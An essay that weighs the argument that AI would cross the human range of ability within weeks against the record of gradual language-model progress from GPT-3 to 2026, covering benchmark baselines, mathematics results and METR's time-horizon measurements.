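# Slow and broad progress of large language models as a reply to the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly

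## What is the argument that AI will cross the human range quickly, and what is the reply?

The fast-crossing argument holds that artificial intelligence (AI) will pass from the weakest to the strongest human ability in hours, weeks or months, so there will be no long period in which machines are about as capable as people. Writers on AI risk developed it mainly between 2008 and 2015, before the large language models that now dominate the field existed. A common reply is that these models have improved step by step since 2020, on many kinds of task, and have spent years at levels comparable to people.

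A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict text from much of the internet, and it picks up grammar, facts and some skill at solving problems in the process. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Accounts of these models' progress usually start with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020.

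A reasoning model is a language model with an extra stage of training, called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The resulting model works through a problem at length before it answers.

Researchers use benchmarks to compare models with each other or with people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions scored by the percentage answered correctly.

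The human range is the span of performance on a task from a weak or untrained person to the best living expert. In chess, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts it at roughly 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Each task has its own range, so a machine can be far above the human range in arithmetic and below it in folding laundry. The fast-crossing argument applies the idea to intelligence as a whole.

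### The chart and the argument

The argument draws on a picture from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew two scales of intelligence. The first, the scale of everyday life, runs from a "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end and continues right toward minds such as a planet-sized computer. He put the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he called whatever genetic differences set Einstein apart "engine tweaks". He thought a chimpanzee's brain differs from a human one by much more than that. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the drawing in 2006, told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

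A list of shared parts is weak support for the chart. A commenter on the original post at the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice have those three parts too, so by the same reasoning the distance from mouse to Einstein would be tiny. The chart depends mainly on the judgement that human brains differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from chimpanzee brains. That is plausible as anatomy, but this doesn't establish that it is useful to an engineer.

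The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and drew a conclusion about time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay against the book, restates the step: the gap between a very dull human and a very brilliant one may be small on the full spectrum of possible minds, so improving an AI through and beyond that gap may take much less time than people expect. Bostrom also had a simple model of the speed, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives as

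rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by applying effort. If both stay constant while AI is inside the human range, it follows that

crossing time = width of the human range × recalcitrance / optimization power

So a narrow range gives a short crossing only if improvement does not become much harder within it. Bostrom thought improvement would probably become easier or stay equally hard. For instance, a human-level system could read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it more hardware. He also expected effort to rise, first because success attracts investment and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. A good objection to the point about reading, raised in the discussion under the guide, is that a system would surely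 have used such an easy source of improvement on its way to human level. Language models support this objection, since they became capable by reading much of the internet.

Put together from these sources, the fast-crossing argument runs as follows.

1. Human minds differ little in design, so on a scale with room for every possible mind the weakest and the strongest human lie close together.
2. A small difference in design takes little work to cross. The step from the weakest to the strongest human ability is therefore small beside the step from nothing to the weakest.
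3. Progress will not slow down when AI enters the human range, and it may speed up.
4. The top of the human range is no barrier, only the best that one species has happened to produce.
5. Therefore AI will cross the human range in a short time, and there will be no long human-level period.

The closeness of two points on a chart implies only that the crossing would be short relative to earlier progress, and it could still take years. If AI research took seventy years to reach the level of the weakest human, a crossing ten times as quick would take seven years. Concluding that it would take weeks requires a strong form of the third premise, which in most versions means an AI that improves its own design.

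### How fast "fast" was

Yudkowsky did name a speed in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from the start of December 2008 in his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He predicted a sudden jump in the capability of one AI and explained that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. Ten days later he wrote that his core argument did not require one-week speed and would still hold if the rise took two years. Hanson answered that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. A human-level period of eighteen months would contradict his first statement but fit his later one, while a period of five years would contradict both.

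The best-known illustration comes from *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He described a "hard takeoff" in which an AI crosses the whole human range within a month. A toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was then unsolved, and started building a ring around the sun.

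His reasons came mostly from evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from those hominids to people with nuclear weapons. If animals were scored by how much evolutionary work it took to produce them, he suggested, nematodes might get 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99 and modern humans 100. Human brains also stopped growing for reasons that would not apply to a computer, such as the width of the birth canal. So researchers might need a few basic principles to build something at cow level, and might then reach and pass human intelligence by simulating more neurons.

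Two years later Alexander was less sure. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out the argument that if AI reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. He had found this convincing, and Go had seemed to confirm it, since programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a champion within about six months. But in the longer record collected by the researcher Katja Grace, machines usually took decades to get from mediocre to excellent human play. He thought this might be explained by redrawing the scale, with chimpanzees at 20, the village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, so that most of it lies within the human range.

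The same writer thus put chimpanzees at 99 percent of the human score in one post and at a tenth of Einstein's in the next. Neither set of numbers measures anything, so a writer can redraw the chart freely, and it can settle little without evidence from machines.

### Three claims in one picture

People have used the chart to support three different claims, and it helps to keep them apart.

The fast-crossing argument is that AI will cross the human range in hours, weeks or months of calendar time. Alexander's examples of the cow and of two days in January 2040 illustrate this, as does Yudkowsky's definition of "fast". Dated results from real systems can test the claim directly.

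Another argument is that a developer who has a system at the bottom of the human range needs little more computing power, data or research to reach the top. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky drew evidence from the neighbouring step, from chimpanzee to human. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Yet they do not seem to need a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's brain, or a thousand times the genes. He concluded that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns, up to at least the human level. If that holds for machines, crossing the human range should take only modest additional resources.

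However, the cost of crossing the human range does not determine how long it takes. A crossing might need only ten times more computing power and still last years, if the data centres take that long to build. An enormously expensive crossing might be over in months if somebody paid for it.

The remaining claim is that human minds fill a small region of the space of possible minds, with a great deal of room above them. This is the closest to what *My Childhood Role Model* explicitly states. The claim includes no timeline, so even if AI took fifty years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, the planet-sized computer could still lie as far to the right as Yudkowsky drew it.

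The argument is most vulnerable where it infers from the similarity of human brains that little engineering effort separates them, and AI Impacts disputes that inference. They distinguish how widely people differ in performance from how much work it takes to build a machine that covers the difference. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will differ in ability however hard the brain was to design. Similarly, breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. In the extreme case, a dead brain and a living one have nearly the same architecture, yet nobody supposes that an engineer who had built the first would be close to building the second.

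This seems to me a sound objection to the inference, but it does not show that the crossing is slow.

AI Impacts offers a few cases of slow progress through the human range. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800. Go programs took around twenty-five years to cover most of the human range, and checkers programs took about forty to get from challenging a respectable amateur to world-class play. These times are strong evidence against a general rule that machines cross the human range quickly. However, nearly all the cases are board games, and AI Impacts allows that general intelligence may behave differently. In 2015, a defender of the fast-crossing argument could fairly have said that the argument was never about systems like chess programs.

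### The reply

Hanson (2010) gave a reason to expect gradual progress well before large language models existed. *Is the City-ularity Near?* compares minds to cities. Nobody expects a deep theory of cities to make one city suddenly and vastly better than all the others, because a city works well when many details are right and fit together. Hanson argued that minds are also vast structures of interdependent parts, and that they too improve best bit by bit. An analogy like this shows little more than that gradual progress is possible.

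Language models turned the dispute into one about a record. In the same form as the argument, the reply is this:

1. From GPT-3 in 2020 through the reasoning models of 2025, language models improved gradually.
2. They improved on many tasks at once.
3. They stayed for years at levels comparable to people.
4. Therefore a human-level period exists, and AI does not cross the human range in hours, weeks or months.

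The second premise makes the reply stronger than the example of chess did. A chess program may improve slowly for reasons peculiar to chess, but a system that writes, translates, programs and answers medical questions is much closer to the general AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. The third premise is the hardest to make precise. Alexander noted in 2017 that self-driving cars seemed to be better than people at judging distances and worse at coping with ice on the road, and that "human level" might be only the average of the two. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* goes further and questions whether all intelligent beings can be ranked, even roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. If there is no such line, both sides have a problem, because Yudkowsky's chart measures nothing and the reply needs a more exact meaning for "comparable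 to people" than a position on the line.

If the three premises are true, they contradict the claim about calendar time, at least for language models. Yudkowsky himself conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long this stretch would take. The premises bear less on the claim about resources, because spending grew fast during the years of gradual progress, and they hardly bear on how much room there is above the human range. To apply to future AI, the reply also needs a premise that people often leave out, which is that stronger systems will come from the same kind of process, at roughly the same pace, even once AI does much of the research.

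The dispute matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. A long human-level period would leave time to test systems slightly below human level, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. A commenter under *How Smart Are Humans?* thinks near-human systems are probably easier to align, and people could perhaps use them to help align stronger ones. If the crossing takes weeks, people will have to solve most of the problem beforehand and without that help.

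## How did language models move through the human range between 2020 and 2026?

On most tasks where researchers have compared language models with people, the models took between one and four years to progress from the score of an ordinary or lightly trained person to that of an expert. In mathematics they went further, and by the autumn of 2026 they were helping to solve problems that no living mathematician had been able to solve. These timings are less certain than they look, because many are based on only a few human test-takers or on an unrepresentative group.

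### The models in order

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. It wrote fluent paragraphs that tended to wander, and it could add two-digit numbers reliably but mostly failed with four-digit ones. GPT-3.5, a successor with extra training in following instructions, reached the wider public in November 2022 through the chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

For about a year after that, other developers were mainly catching up. *Superhuman?*, an essay from the spring of 2024, counted only two other models in GPT-4's class, Google's Gemini Advanced and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It called it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 marked an upper bound, which turned out to be right. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and in December it announced a stronger one, o3. During 2025 Google, Anthropic and several Chinese developers released reasoning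 models of their own. The most striking results of 2026 came from unreleased models, including a research version of Claude and an internal OpenAI model.

Language models improved more steadily on average than in any one skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Models got sharply better at this once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. Developers then trained reasoning models to work this way.

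*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates when language models passed different levels of human skill. It places groups of people on a scale that the research group Epoch AI built from many benchmarks, and compares them with the best model at each date. On technical and scientific tests, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. They are forecast to pass top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. These dates exclude benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, and they are based on sparse human scores. It is easier to see who the people were in comparisons on individual tasks.

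### Six kinds of task

The longest run of exam scores comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. According to *Superhuman?*, non-specialists score 35% and experts score about 90% in their own fields. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 scored about 44% when the test appeared in 2020, so language models were already within the human range on this measure. GPT-3.5 reached 70%, GPT-4 reached 86%, and o1 scored just over 90% in September 2024.

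Progress was faster in graduate science. GPQA is a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised, and that the best model in late 2023 scored 39%. That model, a version of GPT-4, was already slightly ahead of skilled people from other fields, who scored 34% with web access and usually spent more than half an hour on each question. Within about a year, reasoning models had passed the experts. On Diamond, the most carefully vetted part of the test, o1 scored about 78%. Epoch AI later audited the Diamond questions and found the large majority valid, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain the result.

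The best-known early human baseline in competition mathematics comes from a few people who took MATH, a benchmark of problems from school contests. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that a computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. GPT-3 scored below 10%. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific text, reached 50% in June 2022, and o1 scored about 95% in September 2024.

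The Olympiad itself is a harder test, since its six problems are new every year and require full proofs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes two attempts by Google DeepMind. In 2024, its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. The best students still did better that year, with five getting full marks.

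Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, ranks a large number of human programmers. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the average contestant by generating huge numbers of candidate programs and filtering them. GPT-4 could do much more than write contest programs, but in March 2023 OpenAI placed it in the bottom 5% of contestants. Eighteen months later, OpenAI placed o1 above 89% of them. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. But contest problems are short and exactly stated, and *Superhuman?* observed in 2024 that AI still struggled to code complex products without human help. Researchers measure longer work separately, using time horizons and paid freelance projects.

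In medicine, language models passed exam-style tests before they did well in simulated consultations. At the end of 2022, a Google model answered about two thirds of a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, where roughly 60% is a pass. In a study Google published in January 2024, actors playing patients texted with one of 20 primary care doctors or with a newer Google model. Doctors who rated the conversations put the model ahead on 28 of 32 characteristics and level on the other four, and the actors preferred it on 24 of 26 scales.

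Research mathematics has no ordinary baseline, because untrained people cannot do it. The lower end of the range has to be a result that a competent specialist could get with some effort, and AI reached that point around May 2025. By then, a team of mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system uses a language model to propose programs and keeps the best ones. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), team member Javier Gómez-Serrano says an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

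The next advances came between August and October 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts this as the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. By mid-October, AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta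 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had managed to understand the argument, which is unusual for an AI proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. The certificate does not cover how Alpöge found the proof, but *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude".

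Mathematicians can check this proof but do not yet understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still reduces the argument to thirteen statements it does not prove. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows a person and a model together going beyond what any person had done, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

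The table puts the dates side by side. The last column counts from the lower baseline to the latest date in the row.

| Kind of task | Lower baseline reached | Expert baseline reached | Best people passed | Years in the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and professional subjects (MMLU) | Non-specialists, 35%: by 2020 | Experts in their own fields, about 90%: September 2024 | No score exists for the best people | At least 4 |
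| Graduate science (GPQA) | Skilled people from other fields, 34%: March 2023 | Specialists, 65 to 74%: September 2024 | No score exists for the best people | About 1½ |
| Competition mathematics | One doctoral student, 40% on MATH: June 2022 | Olympiad gold medal: July 2025 | Not by July 2025 | At least 3 |
| Programming contests | Average contestant: February 2022 | Top 11% of contestants: September 2024 | Best university team: September 2025 | About 3½ |
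| Medical diagnosis | Pass mark of the licensing exam: December 2022 | 20 primary care doctors: January 2024 | Google's study did not test this | At least 1 |
| Research mathematics | Results within a specialist's reach: May 2025 | A bound beyond any earlier human result: August 2026 | Navier-Stokes and Riemann: September to November 2026 | About 1½ |

These are publication dates, and the companies had usually finished training the models some months earlier. The bottom row is short partly because it starts with work that takes a specialist months. If mathematics counts as one subject, models took about four and a half years to go from the reluctant doctoral student's level in June 2022 to the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That is probably the most informative figure in the record, because mathematics has no maximum score at which the measurement has to stop.

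### Who the humans were

The dispute over GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. American law graduates must pass this exam to practise. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. At face value, language models crossed most of the range of aspiring lawyers in the four months between the two releases, as quickly as the fast-crossing argument predicts.

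Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later examined the comparison. The 90th percentile came from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the usual candidates. Against July candidates, GPT-4 ranked no higher than about the 69th percentile. Among those who passed, it ranked at about the 48th, near the middle of the newly qualified. *Superhuman?* gives the same two figures and adds that passing the bar does not make anyone a good lawyer. The exam result is therefore weak evidence of how far GPT-4 was from an excellent attorney.

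The higher figure is still repeated. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) now carries an editor's note saying that GPT-4 scores better than 89% of humans on the bar exam and on two admissions tests. The bar exam claim is wrong. GPT-4 beat far more than 89% of all humans, because most have never studied law and would fail, but only about half of the people who had qualified.

A weak group of experts makes the human range look narrow and the crossing quick, as it did here. A weak lower group makes the crossing look slow, because models seem to enter the range early. This may have happened with MMLU, whose non-specialists were workers from an online job site and scored 35%, not far above guessing. If a careful adult would score 50%, models entered the range with GPT-3.5 or shortly before it, and the crossing took two or three years instead of the four shown in the table.

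How far a wrong baseline shifts a date depends on how fast scores are rising at that point. Roughly,

error in the date = error in the baseline / yearly gain in score

On GPQA, the best score rose from 39% for GPT-4 to about 78% for o1 eighteen months later, or 26 points a year. At that rate, the choice between the two expert figures, 65% and 74%, changes the date when models passed experts by only about four months. On MMLU, scores had almost stopped rising by the time models neared the expert level. GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023 and o1 passed 90% a year and a half later, so an expert baseline four points lower would make the crossing date eighteen months earlier.

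The 90% figure also describes a group of experts who each answer in their own field. No one is an expert in all 57 subjects, so GPT-4, and perhaps even GPT-3.5, may already have beaten every living individual on the test as a whole. Whether that counts as passing the human range depends on whether the model is compared with one person or with a group of experts.

Two other faults affect particular rows. Google's study had doctors work by text message, which they don't normally do, so it removed much of what they are good at but kept what a language model is good at. With any older exam, the questions may have been in the model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. The Olympiad avoids this because its problems are new. Reassuringly, progress there was also quick, from silver to gold in one year.

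Together, these faults could move most of the dates by months and some by a year or two. A difference between, say, eighteen months and three years should therefore not carry much weight, but errors of this size could not reduce the crossing to weeks.

### Earlier machines

Language models can be compared with board game programs, which took decades to cross the human range. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level in 1957 to a higher rating than any person in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The count continues past the defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 because a player can lose a match to a weaker opponent. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020)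 gives between 33 and 38 years for English draughts (checkers). For limit poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years from better than average to unbeatable.

AI took about 20 years to cross the human range in StarCraft, a strategy video game. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the start to the game's release in 1998 and the end to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional. Both dates are uncertain. The first relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and many observers attribute AlphaStar's win to controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees with them in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. The draughts dates are also uncertain, since they come mainly from Wikipedia, and the program that took the title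 in 1994 did so after six draws, when the champion withdrew because he had cancer. Still, an error of five years would make little difference to a crossing that took thirty.

ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, is the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that AI crossed the human range in three years, from 2012 to 2015. The lower baseline was five people, the researchers and a few friends, who labelled between 74% and 89% of the images correctly. The upper baseline was a single trained annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. Few people practise labelling photographs, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do it after years of training. Chess champions have trained since childhood, which extends the human range in chess upward. Part of the gap between three years for ImageNet and 49 for chess is therefore due to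 differences in human training rather than in AI progress.

The time taken to cross the human range also depends on how that range is defined. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives four years for the same machines in the same contest, from 2013, when programs made about twice as many errors as people, to 2017, when they made half as many as people.

Language models also took longer to cross the human range in fields where people train to be champions. They needed three years or more in programming contests and the Olympiad, compared with about a year and a half on GPQA. The two contests are the fairest comparison with chess and Go, and they suggest that language models crossed the range five to fifteen times faster than game programs did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which charts benchmarks from 1998 to 2024, likewise finds that on some recent benchmarks models went from scoring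 poorly to outscoring the human subjects, who were often experts, in a short period.

Language models stayed at levels comparable to people for two to five years. This supports the reply only in part, because the older record had led people to expect decades.

### Alexander's month, dated

In a 2015 illustration, Alexander imagined an AI going from the level of a cow to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one month. About six and a half years passed between GPT-3 in May 2020 and the Lean proof in November 2026, which is 78 times as long.

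GPT-3 is a poor match for the cow in Alexander's story, since it could already write an essay and beat the online workers on MMLU. A weaker model would be a fairer starting point and make the interval longer. The end point is also a poor match, because Alexander's AI worked alone, while a mathematician guided Claude for months. The last stretch was closer to the speed of his story, since only three months passed between Claude's failed attempt in August and the proof.

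A year after the post about the cow, Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* described slower possibilities, which fit events better. In its slow takeoff, machines match an average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. In its moderate takeoff, they match an average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and in its fast takeoff, they pass through the whole range in days or weeks. Models passed average people on technical tests in late 2022, and four years later one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If that proof counts as matching Einstein, the real interval was four times as long as in the moderate takeoff and about a twelfth as long as in the slow one. Alexander expected only the slow takeoff to give people decades to work with the machines as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions for cooperation.

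## How fast has the length of tasks that models can do grown, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

In 2020, GPT-3 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person nine seconds. By spring 2026, the best model measured by METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that evaluates AI models, could do the same for tasks that take about two working days. METR finds that this task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster since 2023. At the rates measured so far, models take five to ten years to get from one-minute tasks to tasks that fill a working year. Reanalysis has largely supported the growth rate. The figures for individual models are much less certain and can often be off by a factor of two or more, and those at the top of the range are still extrapolated.

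### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which announced the method, gives a reason for this. AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step, so longer tasks should be harder for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, at which the model has an even chance of success.

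The measurement has four steps.

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score. The suite it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short one may ask for a fact that is easy to look up, and a longer one may ask for a trained classifier.
2. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually about four attempts per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years of experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating.
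3. METR runs the model on every task several times, at present six. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it act step after step until it finishes or uses up its budget.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the task length where the curve passes through 50%. It does the same at 80%.

The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

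ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α stands for how capable the model is, and β for how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At an even chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386, which gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386/β)

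*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's two figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 137 minutes to 25 is about 5.5, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds of 80% success are 1.386, so β is 1.386 / 2.45, or 0.565. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. On the fitted curve, it completes a 15-minute task 86% of the time and an eight-hour task 26% of the time.

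The same curve implies that GPT-5 reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure therefore only illustrates how much a horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

GPT-5 has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but it often gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a single task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore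 adds little information, and a better estimate requires more tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are for people new to the project, so a two-hour task in METR's suite is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

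### From nine seconds to sixteen hours

METR has used two task suites for its published series, and their figures are not fully interchangeable. The table shows which suite each estimate comes from. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes; 4 minutes when remeasured | 1.0; 1.1 |
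| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | 1.1 |

The horizon grew more than 6,000-fold from GPT-3 to Mythos Preview, or between twelve and thirteen doublings in six years. The growth came in many steps. The largest ratio between neighbouring rows is eighteenfold, from GPT-4 to o3, but these models are two years apart and others came between them. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon grew eightfold in one year. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt likewise concluded that progress that year had been faster than the long-run trend but without large jumps.

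Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than threefold growth per year, and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. The January 2026 revision, which added long tasks and removed flawed ones, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or sevenfold growth per year. METR's next update, dated 20 November 2026, reportedly gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year.

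That update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and the models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

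Forecasters have erred in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, revisits her prediction of 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected the longest horizon to exceed 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

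AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted much faster growth. A commenter under tdo's post read its steepest curve as an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The February 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6 at 80% was 1 hour 3 minutes. Progress at the 50% level was therefore faster than Cotra had expected, but at the 80% level it was well short of the scenario's curve.

Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the change of suite. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a horizon of nine minutes on the original suite but only four on the revised one, and a lower starting point makes later growth look steeper. Two years later, Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. The growth between the two models works out to one doubling every 4.7 months if GPT-4's horizon is taken as nine minutes, and one every 3.9 months if it is taken as four.

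The change of suite is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. Even the slower of the two growth rates calculated above gives a doubling time well under seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, which included METR's horizon and Epoch's own index of many benchmarks. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

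### Too few long tasks

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to estimate it. Success on an easy task shows only that the horizon is probably longer than that task. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks in the suite, the fitted curve passes through 50% at or beyond the edge of the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of results.

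By 2026 METR was running short of tasks long enough to test the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes how the January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but a month later this was barely enough. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

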